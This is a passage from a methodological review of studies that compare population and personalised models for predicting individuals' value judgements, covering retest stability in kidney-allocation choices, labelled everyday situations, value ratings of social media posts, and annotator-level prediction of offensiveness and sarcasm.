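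People also use rating scales differently. Heynicke, Rau and colleagues (2022) analysed more than a million judgements of other people's personalities, in which groups of 200 people judged 200 others on 30 items. Raters differed in how readily they agreed with statements in general, how positively they judged people, and how readily they agreed with statements about particular traits. Agreeing that a person is both tidy and messy reflects the rater's habit of answering rather than an unusual view of that person.

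Researchers can check for the habit of agreeing by asking opposite questions. If Alice's friend agrees that an evening promoted enjoyment and also agrees that it hindered enjoyment, neither answer is much use.

High agreement also needs checking. The annotators whom Homayounirad and colleagues studied all had a Western background, so a more varied group might disagree about some of the arguments on which all four agreed.

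### Repeating the same moral question

Retests help separate lasting disagreement from noise. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two retest studies about kidney transplants. Participants repeatedly chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger study, the descriptions listed the years of life each patient would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

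The participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, and the researchers varied the order of the patients and of their features to make participants less likely to recognise the repeats. They analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruited for the smaller study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the larger one.

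Boerstler and colleagues defined *stability* as the share of a participant's answers to a repeated question that matched their most common answer. With two possible answers, it cannot fall below 50%. In the larger study, average stability was about 99% or higher for three pairs with an obvious choice, but 86% to 88% for three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer to each of the six pairs every time.

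These figures can also show how much of the disagreement was personal. The table covers one obvious pair and the three controversial ones. Its last two columns give the estimated chance that two answers match, based on the published averages and standard deviations.

| Share choosing the more popular patient | Average stability | Two different people match | One person matches their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
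| 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 72% | 88% | 60% | 82% |
| 63% | 86% | 53% | 79% |
| 53% | 86% | 50% | 80% |

For the pair in the last row, participants as a group were almost evenly split. Tossing a coin for each answer would also produce an even split, but average stability over 20 answers would be only about 59%. The participants' stability was much higher, so most of them must have leaned consistently towards one patient or the other. A population model could do little better than chance on this question, while a personal model could learn which way each person leaned. For the obvious pair, there were almost no individual differences for a personal model to learn.

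Boerstler and colleagues themselves got a less encouraging result with another method. They trained a separate model on each participant's choices in each session, then checked how often two models would choose the same patient from each possible pair. In the larger study, models from different sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. They were surprised that people resembled themselves only slightly more than they resembled others.

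But this comparison probably understates how much people differ. The comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within a person used models fitted to a single session of about 60 answers. With so little data, two models of the same person will differ partly by chance. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, models of the same participant from different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time. Many possible pairs also have an obvious choice, which raises agreement between different people.

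### Why people change their answers

Rushing does not seem to explain why participants changed their answers. In the larger study, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the most evenly divided pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. A confirmation window also let participants correct mistaken clicks, but they did so in fewer than 2% of cases.

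Close calls explained more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then calculated a priority score for both patients. Participants' answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. For the controversial pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, so they could give different answers on different days without having changed their minds.

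People also change their judgments about dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not sacrifice some people to save others.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, confirmed the pattern in 404 people who had completed three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. These rates may be underestimates for the general public, because the 404 were the people who kept coming back, out of 1,227 who had passed the attention checks, and they may have been more conscientious.

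Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of a participant's sessions to see how the models changed. They split participants at the median by how stable their answers were, and again by how stable their models were. Among the 147 people who were stable on both measures, the models came to depend on fewer features over the sessions. We can't tell why from the choices alone. These people may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case their later answers are the better guide.

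The 153 people who were unstable on both measures kept using many features but changed how much each one counted. Personal models were much less accurate for them. One type of neural network, trained on each participant's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these people than for those who were stable on both measures. For three of the four sessions used to train this network, its error rate for the unstable participants also rose significantly as more questions passed since training.

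An agent's developer then has to decide which answers the agent should follow. Keswani and colleagues argue that the agent should take account of changes that come from reflection but ignore those from fatigue or inattention. They suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices to tell these changes apart. If Alice says she no longer enjoys cards because the group has started playing for money, the agent has grounds to trust her new label. If she cannot say why she answered differently, it might be better to ask her again another day.

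### Personal and unstable judgements

The evidence suggests that people largely agree about obvious cases and, to a lesser extent, about what a situation is like. Their judgements seem to differ more when considerations conflict and people weigh them differently, as with the controversial kidney pairs. A person who finds the considerations nearly balanced tends to give unstable answers. The same question can therefore get a stable, personal answer from one user and an unstable answer from another. For example, Alice may be certain that she dislikes cards, while her friend, who enjoys the company but hates losing, gives a different answer each week.

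These results may not carry over to value-relevant judgements. In the kidney studies, laypeople had to choose between strangers, could not say that the patients were equally deserving, and had no personal stake in the result. People judging their own evenings have more experience to draw on and can answer *does not affect*, so they may be more consistent. But they may be less consistent if their mood affects how they remember the evening.

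The difference between personal and unstable judgements matters especially for active learning, which usually selects the items whose predictions are least certain. If the prediction about the card evening is uncertain because people differ, one answer from Alice would be valuable, but if the reason is that Alice herself is torn, her answer would be among the least reliable she could give. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult questions reveal the most about where a person draws the line, even though people answer them least consistently. A user-involved model could repeat a few of these questions in a later session and give less weight to the answers that change. This would require extra effort from the user, and each repeated question would take the place of a new one.

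## Direct tests: everyday situations and social media posts

Two studies have directly compared population and personal models on value-relevant judgements. In one, eight people labelled short descriptions of everyday situations. In the other, more than a thousand people rated posts from the social network X. The personal models predicted people's labels better in both studies, but it is less clear how much of this advantage came from information about the person.

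### Eight readers of other people's situations

The situations come from the 2020 study in which 150 people each described two social situations from the past few days. Kola and colleagues had 283 descriptions. In one, a participant talked to their boss about unclear expectations at work, and the two agreed after a slightly confrontational conversation. Participants also rated their situations on the eight DIAMONDS dimensions and on how they affected a list of values. For the new experiment, the researchers chose enjoyment of life because more situations affected it than affected any other value.

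They first trained population models to predict a describer's label from that describer's eight ratings. They trained on 75% of the situations and tested on the rest, about 71. The best model was a multi-layer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. It got 72% of the test labels right, compared with 34% for random guessing, so the describers' reactions must have had something in common. Kola (2022), in *Enabling Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents*, found similar regularities for other values. For example, situations high in adversity tended to demote safety, and those high in duty and intellect tended to promote capability and helpfulness.

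Eight new participants, recruited among university employees and through social media, then read the descriptions and labelled each as promoting, demoting or not affecting enjoyment of life. As the researchers expected, the population models did worse on these readers' labels than on the describers'.

| Model | Describers' labels | Readers' labels, average | Readers' labels, range |
|---|---|---|---|
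| Multi-layer perceptron | 72% | 53% | 42–61% |
| XGBoost | 67% | 54% | 46–64% |
| Random forest | 66% | 53% | 44–62% |
| Decision tree | 57% | 50% | 44–56% |
| Random guessing | 34% | 34% | 31–37% |

A decision tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Positivity is above 5. XGBoost and random forests each combine many trees.

These figures are rough because there were only 71 test situations. The margin of error around 72% runs from about 61% to 82%, and the perceptron's lead over XGBoost is three or four situations. Because the perceptron was the best of four models on the same test set, its 72% is probably a little too high, which exaggerates the drop. Still, every model did worse for the readers on average, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

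The differences between the readers are less certain. The gap between the perceptron's best and worst results was 19 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 17 points if the perceptron were equally accurate for all eight readers and its errors for different readers were independent.

### Other explanations for the drop

Kola and colleagues conclude that people subjectively interpret how situations affect values. This may be true, but the readers' labels differed from the describers' in several other ways.

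The readers instead judged how, from their perspective, each situation affected enjoyment of life for the person who had described it. A reader who hates cards should therefore answer "promotes" if that person seems to have had fun playing them. Two readers may disagree because their tastes differ or because one is better at guessing how a stranger felt.

The describers also supplied the model's input. If a bad mood lowered both a describer's Positivity rating and the enjoyment label, the model could use the rating to predict the label, but a reader who saw only a sentence or two might see no sign of the mood. The researchers assume that readers would have rated the situations' characteristics much as the describers did, because Rauthmann and colleagues found a moderately strong correlation between two people's ratings. But that correlation averaged 0.64, so one person's ratings account for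 only about 41% of the variance in another's.

The response format differed too. Describers used the slider, where anything from −3 to 3 counted as no effect, while readers chose directly between the three labels. Suppose 14 of the 71 test situations were mildly pleasant. Their describers chose 2 or 3 on the slider, which became *does not affect*, while all the readers chose *promotes*. A model that predicted the describers' labels perfectly would get 20% of every reader's labels wrong, even though the readers agreed with each other completely and may have seen the situations the same way the describers did.

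A fairer test, which the study doesn't include, would be to train a population model on seven readers' labels and test it on the eighth reader's. All the labels would then come from the same question and format, so the remaining errors would better reflect differences between readers. The study also doesn't report how often the eight readers agreed with each other, the simplest measure of subjectivity.

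### What active learning added

To personalise the perceptron, the researchers started with ten situations labelled by the people who described them. They then used active learning to add each reader's own labels for up to 200 more situations, one query at a time. The personalised model became more accurate than the population model for seven of the eight readers. Accuracy tended to level off after about 70 queries.

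If each personalised model had been equally likely to do better or worse, seven or more successes out of eight would occur only 3.5% of the time. The eight results aren't fully independent, because everyone labelled the same situations, but luck is not the most likely explanation. It is harder to tell what the personalised models learned. By the end, each had about as many labelled situations as the population model, but 200 of its labels came from the reader it had to predict. From these it could learn how readers in general use the three labels, or how they guess a stranger's feelings from a short text. Either would improve its accuracy even if it learned nothing about how this reader differs from the other seven.

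Kola and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of some personalised models to noise, since readers labelled other people's situations working from text, while the model used psychological characteristics. But the same noise could explain why the population model did badly on the readers' labels.

There is no own-majority baseline either. For the describers, the results for random guessing allow a rough estimate. A random guesser's *precision* for a label (the share of its predictions of that label that are right) should roughly equal how common the label is. The weighted average over the three labels was 0.41, which suggests the most common label covered about half of the test situations, so the perceptron's 72% was probably well above this baseline. But for almost any reader in the table, if that reader had labelled 60% of situations *promotes*, a model that always answered "promotes" would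 beat the population model, and could match a personalised model that seemed to have learned a lot.

The levelling off after 70 queries also doesn't show that the model chose its questions well. Seventy random situations might have been just as useful, and the study has no comparison with random queries.

According to Kola and colleagues, the personalised model needs only 30% of the training data that the population model uses. This figure counts labels regardless of who supplies them. The population model needs no labels from the user, but the personalised model needs about 70 for a single value, which would take five weeks to collect if an agent asked about two situations a day.

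The readers completed one survey, and the researchers looked up the stored answers whenever the model made a query, so no reader interacted with a model. This is a reasonable, inexpensive way to compare models, but only studies with live users can show whether people would answer the questions in daily life. In practice, situations also occur one at a time, so an agent can't pick the most informative of 200. The researchers propose that the agent instead decide after each new situation whether to ask about it.

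Others could fill some of these gaps without collecting new data. Kola, Isufaj and Jonker (2022) published the 283 situations, with labels from both the describers and the readers, in *Data and Code for Manuscript Predicting How Social Situations Affect Personal Values*. The files should be enough to calculate each reader's most common label, train a model on the other readers, and replace the chosen queries with random ones. But the files can't show how the readers would have judged situations in their own lives.

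### Values in posts on X

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) avoided several of these problems by using labels from the same people for every model. The labels recorded which of the 19 values in Schwartz's finer list a social media post expresses. A post could express a value by supporting or opposing it, so a post that mocks a religious custom may still express tradition.

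To get realistic posts, the researchers recruited 281 Americans and used a browser extension to download posts from their feeds. They removed posts that were private, explicit or hard to understand, then sampled the rest so that rarer values would appear more often. Another 1,079 Americans each rated 30 randomly assigned posts, scoring each value from 0 to 6. The final data set covers 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

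Rating 19 values for each post would take a long time, so participants began with broad groups of values and then rated specific values only within the groups they had marked as present. They also completed a short training and had to pass a test on four posts with fairly obvious answers. Misunderstandings of the value words should therefore explain less of their disagreement than they would without training, though probably still some of it.

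Participants often focused on different parts of the same post. In a post warning of a solar storm, one participant saw care for others in the author's decision to share the warning, while another thought of the beauty of the northern lights and saw humility and appreciation of nature. Another post was about a football player who had thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One participant saw it as a story about loyalty to people who had supported him, another saw it as a story about his success, and neither seems to have read it carelessly.

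For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly a participant held the value also helped predict whether they would see it in a post. The researchers suggest that people may project their own values onto posts. How important a value is to someone and what they think bears on it are separate questions, but knowing the first may therefore help a model predict the second.

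### How the researchers measured agreement

For each post, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by how strongly a person saw them in it, then correlated this ranking with another person's or a model's. Suppose Alice gives the solar storm post a 5 for nature, a 3 for humility and 0 for everything else, while her friend gives it a 2 for nature, a 1 for humility and 0 for the rest. Their rank correlation is 1 because they put the values in the same order. A person's tendency to give high or low ratings overall therefore affects neither the agreement between people nor a model's score.

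On average, two people's rankings of the same post correlated at 0.201. The researchers point out that this measure makes agreement look low. Most ratings are 0, so if two people each see one value in a post, but a different one, their correlation is about −0.05, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If either person sees no values, the correlation is undefined and the researchers exclude the pair, even if both gave only zeros and so agreed perfectly. They therefore recommend using the correlations to compare models, not to judge how good a model is in absolute terms.

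### Choosing 25 calibration questions

A new user has no history from which a model could learn. The researchers' solution was a fixed questionnaire of 25 calibration questions, chosen to reveal as much as possible about how a person's ratings differ from other people's. They chose the questions in five steps:

1. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values. This gave 570 combinations of a post and a value, each with 51 ratings.
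2. For each combination, the researchers subtracted the average rating, which left only the disagreement. One of the posts was about getting out the nice plates for the holidays. If people on average gave it a 3 for pleasure and Alice gave it a 5, her entry became +2.
3. They applied principal component analysis, a method that finds patterns running through many columns or rows of data at once. The first component is the pattern that explains the most variance, the second explains the most of what remains, and so on. One pattern might be that some people see pleasure in festive posts where others see tradition.
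4. They kept the first 25 components, which together explained 86% of the variance in disagreement.
5. From each component, they took the combination with the largest weight, whether positive or negative, and turned it into a question about how far the post reflects the value.

If many disagreements follow the same few patterns, one answer helps the model predict many other ratings. For example, someone who sees a lot of pleasure in the post about the plates may also see it in birthday greetings.

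The 86% figure is less impressive than it sounds. With 51 raters, removing the averages leaves at most 50 components, so the largest 25 would explain at least half the variance even if everyone had answered at random. A component also summarises 570 ratings, but the questionnaire keeps only one of them, and that rating is itself noisy.

The method also doesn't ensure the questions cover all values. The post about the plates appears twice, once for novelty and once for pleasure, but there is no question about humility or societal security. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say future work should examine whether questions chosen with one group of raters also suit another. As with the everyday situations, nobody compared the chosen questions with the same number of questions picked at random.

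### Combining the answers with a population model

The population model was a version of GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Epstein and colleagues took 1,000 posts with more than six raters each, selected the 600 on which raters agreed most, and *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further) on the average ratings, rounded to whole numbers. The resulting model predicts a post's consensus label for each of the 19 values and gives the same prediction for every user.

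To personalise the predictions, they trained 19 random forests, one for each value. Each forest predicts the user's rating from 44 numbers: the population model's 19 predictions for the post and the user's 25 calibration answers. A tree in the forest for pleasure might first test whether the population model predicts at least a 2 for pleasure, and then whether the user gave the post about the plates more than a 4. The forest averages the predictions of 500 such trees.

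The forests learned from ratings of 3,000 posts, and the researchers tested all models on 1,496 others.

| Source of the ratings | Average rank correlation with an individual's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Consensus of the other raters | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned population model | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

### How much personalising contributed

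People agreed with the personalised model 66% more than with each other (0.334 versus 0.201). But most of this gain didn't require any data about the user. The fine-tuned population model achieved 0.093 of the 0.133 increase, or about 70%. Personalising added the remaining 0.040, a 14% improvement over the population model.

Another person's judgments are also a weak baseline, because they include that person's own reactions and noise, which a model that predicts the average leaves out. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the average of eight or more people.

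A better population model might improve predictions more than personalising did. Suppose each person's ratings combine a view that everyone shares with an unrelated personal part, and people agree equally about all posts. A perfect prediction of the shared view would then correlate with an individual's ratings at the square root of 0.201, or about 0.45. The real limit is probably lower because agreement varies between posts, but the fine-tuned model's 0.294 may still be well below it. That model learned from only 600 posts, and a newer language model might also do better.

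Even the 0.040 may not come entirely from the calibration answers. The forests also learned from thousands of additional ratings how to correct the population model's predictions. If that model gives too much weight to achievement in posts about sport, a forest can correct this for everyone. The forests also make finer distinctions, which alone could raise the rank correlation. The population model learned from whole numbers, so it probably gives many values the same score, while a forest's average over 500 trees rarely produces a tie. If people see slightly more tradition than pleasure in a post, but both averages round to 0, a forest can still rank the two correctly.

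Training the same forests without the 25 calibration answers would show how much these corrections contribute, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes such a test. The appendix does show how much each forest relied on each input. The most important input was typically the population model's prediction for the same value, but the forests also used the calibration answers. This is weak evidence that the answers helped, because a random forest usually gives some importance even to inputs that contain no useful information.

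The model may also have learned something from the answers that would not change what a user sees. Suppose Alice finds more humility in every post than other people do. A model that learns this will score better because it ranks the values within each post more accurately. But the offset adds the same amount to every post's humility score, so it would not change the order of a feed that ranks posts by the values they express, or an agent's ranking of options. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a feed, in which users set the weights and a single language model labels the posts for everybody. Personalised labels would improve that feed only if they changed which posts express a value more than others, and the headline correlations don't show whether they would.

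### Predictions for new users

The calibration questions are meant for new users, but the test included no new users. Epstein and colleagues held out posts rather than people, so the forests had already learned from other ratings by the same participants. On average, about 17 of the 30 posts each person rated would have been among the 3,000 training posts.

This matters because few people will give exactly the same 25 answers, so the answers can identify a person. A tree with enough branches can separate Alice from nearly everyone else and then base its predictions on her ratings of those 17 posts. This can happen even though the forests receive no names or user numbers and the researchers say that they don't model individuals directly. If it did happen, the gain for someone who has answered only the 25 questions would be smaller than 0.040. The researchers could test for this by leaving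 out all ratings by some participants during training and then predicting those ratings from the participants' calibration answers alone.

Participants also answered the calibration questions immediately after rating the posts, in a survey that took about an hour. Someone who was tired or irritable may have seen fewer values in both parts. The answers would then help predict that day's ratings but not later ones. Without a retest, it is impossible to rule this out or to tell how much higher than 0.334 any model could score.

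### Which values and which people

People disagreed most about caring, humility and dependability. For each of these, an individual's rating was on average 1.5 to 1.6 points from the average of the other raters. They disagreed least about personal security, where the distance was 0.4 points. The personalised model changed the population model's predictions most for the same three values, by 0.77 points for humility and 0.66 for caring and dependability. It changed them least for personal security, by 0.34 points. Across all 19 values, the model tended to change predictions more for the values people disagreed about more (rank correlation 0.83). Epstein and colleagues conclude that the model improves agreement by adjusting its predictions for the values that people perceive differently.

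This pattern may arise partly because, as with the labelled arguments, a value that people rarely see seems less subjective. Even in posts that GPT-4o had selected for personal security, participants' average rating for it was only 0.6, which left little for a model to adjust, whereas caring averaged 2.6 in the posts selected for it.

Humility is harder to explain because it had the largest adjustment even though no calibration question covers it. The forests may have used a person's answers about other values to predict their view of humility, or they may have corrected the population model's humility predictions for everyone. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o also performed poorly on humility, the only one of the 19 values for which participants didn't rate the posts GPT-4o had selected significantly higher than other posts.

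These results also suggest that how much people disagree about a value depends on the texts they are judging, not only on the value. In the study of arguments by Homayounirad and colleagues, annotators disagreed more about achievement than about universalism. Here, raters disagreed more about universal concern, the closest equivalent of universalism, with an average distance from other raters of 1.4, compared with 1.0 for achievement.

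For each participant, the researchers also calculated how much better the personalised model did than the population model. The gains were larger for men (p = 0.01) and for Republicans (p = 0.03), and age made no detectable difference. The researchers don't report how large these differences were.

Republicans may have gained more from personalisation because a model that predicts the consensus served them less well. They made up about 29% of the participants, so the consensus mostly reflected other people's views, and they were more likely than others to see pleasure, stimulation, humility, nature and both kinds of self-direction in a post. Men were about half of the sample, so being a minority can't explain their larger gain. It also isn't clear whether personalising brought the model's accuracy for these groups up to its accuracy for others, or improved predictions that were already good.

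### Comparing the evidence

The study of posts gives better evidence that personalising helps, because its population and personalised models learned from the same kind of label. Interpreting a gain requires certain comparisons, and the table shows which of them each study reports.

| Comparison | Everyday situations | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own most common or average rating | No | No |
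| Consensus of the other raters | No | Yes, 0.260 |
| Population model trained on the same kind of label | No | Yes, 0.294 |
| The same number of randomly chosen questions | No | No |
| People the model has not learned from | Yes, for the population model | No |
| The same questions on another day | No | No |

The personalised models also needed very different amounts of data from the user. They needed about 70 labels for one value in the study of situations, and 25 answers for 19 values in the study of posts. This is probably mainly because the forests could learn from a thousand other people how calibration answers relate to ratings, while the perceptron had to learn almost everything from one reader. A support agent might therefore need far fewer than 70 labels if it first learned from many other users how their judgements differ. Similarly, Kola and colleagues propose looking for readers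 who share similar views, as in collaborative filtering.

However, recognising a value in a stranger's post is a different task from judging how an evening affected one's own enjoyment of life. Neither study tested a personalised model on people's judgements of their own situations. The 150 describers did make such judgements, but only for two situations each, which is too little data for a personalised model. Kola and colleagues recommend collecting many situations from the same users over a longer period. The population model could then learn from other users' in situ labels, and the personalised model from the user's own.

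## Prediction experiments on other personal judgements

The direct tests left it unclear how much a personalised model gains from information about the person. Larger and newer experiments on offensiveness, sarcasm, hate speech and the quality of chatbot answers help because some include comparisons that both direct tests lacked. These experiments rarely name a value, but someone who calls a comment offensive is probably making much the same judgement as someone who says it demotes respect.

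### Demographic traits

Age, gender, race and education are the easiest personal data to collect, since a user can state them in seconds without labelling anything. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early system that used such traits. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a jury as including annotators from different social groups, with the system combining its predictions for all of them into a joint verdict. But the system also had data on which annotator had given which labels, so its success did not show that the traits were useful.

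*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) separated information about annotators' traits from information about their identity. The study combined five datasets, in which 2,614 people had supplied 147,297 labels rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual labels from four kinds of input. One version received only the text, which makes it a population model. The others also received the annotator's four traits, an arbitrary number that identified the annotator, or both.

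They tested every version on new texts rated by people from the training data, and separately on people the model had never encountered.

| Added to the text | New texts, familiar people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Four traits | Better than text alone | Almost no gain |
| Identifying number | Much better than text alone | Almost no gain |
| Both | About as good as the number alone | Almost no gain |

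Unlike an unfamiliar number, traits could have helped the model predict a new person's labels, because it had been trained on data from other people of the same age, gender, race and education. They didn't, which suggests the model had learned very little about how these traits relate to ratings.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that traits helped with familiar people because the model was using rare combinations of traits to recognise individuals. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with at most a high school education. The gains were largest for people whose combination was unique, with no consistent gain for people with common combinations. Epstein and colleagues' random forests may also have used the calibration answers to recognise individuals.

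Traits may predict so little because members of a group disagree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry Reddit comment about male politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models without training them on the task. They added a profile, such as "woman" or "Black", to the prompt and measured whether the predicted ratings moved closer to the matching group's. A group's ratings are easier to predict than an individual's, but profiles still had almost no effect on average in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. Several of these models predicted offensiveness ratings less accurately with a profile than without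 one.

The profiles seem to have brought out stereotypes. On the five-point scale, Black annotators rated comments 0.21 points more offensive than the average annotator did, but the matching profile raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.32 points. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but their profile still raised the models' ratings by 0.16 points. For politeness, profiles brought predictions closer to people's ratings, mostly because the models rated emails too low without a profile (about 2.5, compared with people's 3.3) and nearly any profile raised the ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. Readers who saw only the improvement could have mistaken this general rise in ratings for accurate prediction of group differences.

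Orlikowski and colleagues cite a more favourable result from a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein. Adding raters' traits to the text improved predictions of their individual ratings, while adding identifiers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Traits also seem to matter more when a text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. A content filter might therefore work better if it took into account whether an insult targets its user, but that is no reason to expect the user's age or gender to predict judgements about card evenings.

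### Past labels

An identifying number helps only because the model learns from the labels that the same person gave in training. There were about 29 to 35 of these labels per person in most of the five datasets, and about 244 in the safety data. From about 30 labels, the model might learn that annotator 72 rarely calls anything very offensive, or that they tolerate swearing but not insults.

The first is only a personal offset, but it alone could raise macro-F1, the score Orlikowski and colleagues used. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The study has no own-majority baseline or pooled offset that would rule out this effect of a personal offset.

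The researchers divided texts by how much their annotators disagreed, then compared the predicted and actual distributions of ratings. Identifiers brought the distributions closer on contested texts, where a personal model should be useful, and made much less difference where people mostly agreed.

A developer who relies on identifiers has to retrain the model for each new user. The alternative is *in-context learning*, in which the prompt contains some of the user's past labels and the model doesn't change. Several teams tried this in a competition that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. One task was to predict how particular annotators had labelled texts from four datasets. The table shows prediction errors, so 0 is perfect. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's actual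 rating, as a share of the scale. For irony and inference, it is an error rate.

| Judgement | Annotators | Most frequent label | Winning team | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a reply is | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Whether a reply is ironic | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| How far two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

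The winners, Sorensen and Choi, fine-tuned a language model on each dataset and filled each prompt with as many of the annotator's past labels as possible. On the six-point sarcasm scale, their predictions were off by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for always giving the most frequent label. On the irony task, their improvement was small, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

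These gains can't show what personalising contributed, because the baseline ignores the text. A population model that could recognise sarcasm would also have beaten it. Sorensen and Choi's experiments, which left out parts of their system, provide better evidence. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the annotators' past labels accounted for large gains on all the datasets, while demographic traits made almost no difference. Another team found that including nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller, fine-tuned model. Since all the test annotators had also appeared in training, that model may have used these traits to recognise individual annotators, as in the study by Orlikowski and colleagues.

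Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, compared ways of choosing which of an annotator's past labels to include as examples in the prompt. They took second place at LeWiDi-2025 with ten examples per annotator. Examples that covered the different labels a person had used gave more consistent predictions than random examples or examples similar to the new text. If Alice calls most evenings enjoyable, ten random evenings may include none that she disliked, which would give the model little evidence for predicting her dislikes.

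For the two tasks with four annotators, the annotators also explained each label, and the three best teams all used these explanations. The low error rates should be treated with some caution, because an explanation written for the item a model has to label would nearly reveal the label. A support agent wouldn't have that explanation, because a user can only explain a judgement after making it. A later experiment with chatbot answers used only explanations of other items, which is fairer.

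In another of the competition's tasks, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each text. The top three teams in the overall ranking did this by predicting each annotator's label and adding up the results. Modelling individuals may therefore improve predictions about a population, even in applications without personalisation.

### Groups of similar annotators

Training on one person's labels works badly if that person has supplied only a few. In a dataset of sentiment ratings in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, one of the 11 annotators gave 7,982 labels and another gave 676. Belay and colleagues therefore trained models on groups of annotators who tended to agree. They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on texts both had labelled, correcting for chance. A clustering algorithm then sorted the annotators into groups, usually three, without needing demographic data, and each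 group's majority label became the training label.

They applied clustering to 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. In 11 of these, combining the three or five group models gave a higher macro-F1 than combining a separate model for each annotator. The researchers scored the combined prediction against the majority label, so the result supports pooling only for reproducing the consensus. They did not measure how well a group's model predicted its members.

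Some of the gains may also come from weak comparison models. For Nigerian Pidgin, macro-F1 rose from 24.0 with separate models to 51.4 with group models. But about 55% of the texts in this dataset are negative, so always predicting "negative" would score about 23.7. A population model trained on majority labels scored 23.5. Both comparison models had apparently learned almost nothing about the texts, so the group models' higher score doesn't show that they captured different outlooks. The researchers could have tested this by predicting each annotator's labels with their own group's model and then with another group's.

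### Written descriptions and interviews

A model can also use a written description of what someone cares about. If Alice wrote that she enjoys company but dislikes competition, that could help the model predict how she would judge card evenings, board games and school sports days, even if she had labelled none of them. Occhipinti and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sorensen and others in which people's values predicted their judgements better than demographics did. This fits the other evidence against relying on traits, but it doesn't show whether a description is more useful than the labels someone could have given in the same time.

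A description's usefulness depends on its detail. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which descriptions were often too sparse or simple to predict preferences on a particular task. One response is to interview people at length. *PERSONAJUDGE* mentions *LLM agents grounded in self-reports enable general-purpose simulation of individuals* (Park and others, 2026), which draws its information about each person from interviews and surveys. An interview may cover many parts of someone's life, including some that a hundred labels for tweets reveal little about, such as evenings with friends.

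When researchers report a model's accuracy on survey questions relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, the score can make an interview seem more useful than it is. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers and an interview-based model gets 68% right, for a relative score of 85%. If a population model gets 64% right, its relative score is 80%, and the interview has added only four correct answers in a hundred. The useful figure for a developer is the difference between the models, especially when each user would have to sit through an interview.

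### Labels with reasons or interface logs

He and colleagues collected several kinds of data from the same people, which makes it possible to compare what each kind adds. They showed 32 professional annotators pairs of chatbot replies and asked, in separate tasks, which reply was more helpful and which was more harmless. Annotators could also answer that neither was better. This comes close to a value-relevant judgement, with helpfulness or harmlessness as the value. Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, making 4,200 judgements in total.

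While the annotators worked, the software logged their clicks, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their work and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers then put one, two, four or eight of a person's judgements into a prompt, either alone or with the logs, the explanations or both. A language model predicted first whether the person would prefer one of the two replies and then, if so, which one. The researchers tried every combination with four language models, which made 64 settings. The examples came from 40 of each person's judgements, and the researchers tested the predictions on the other 60.

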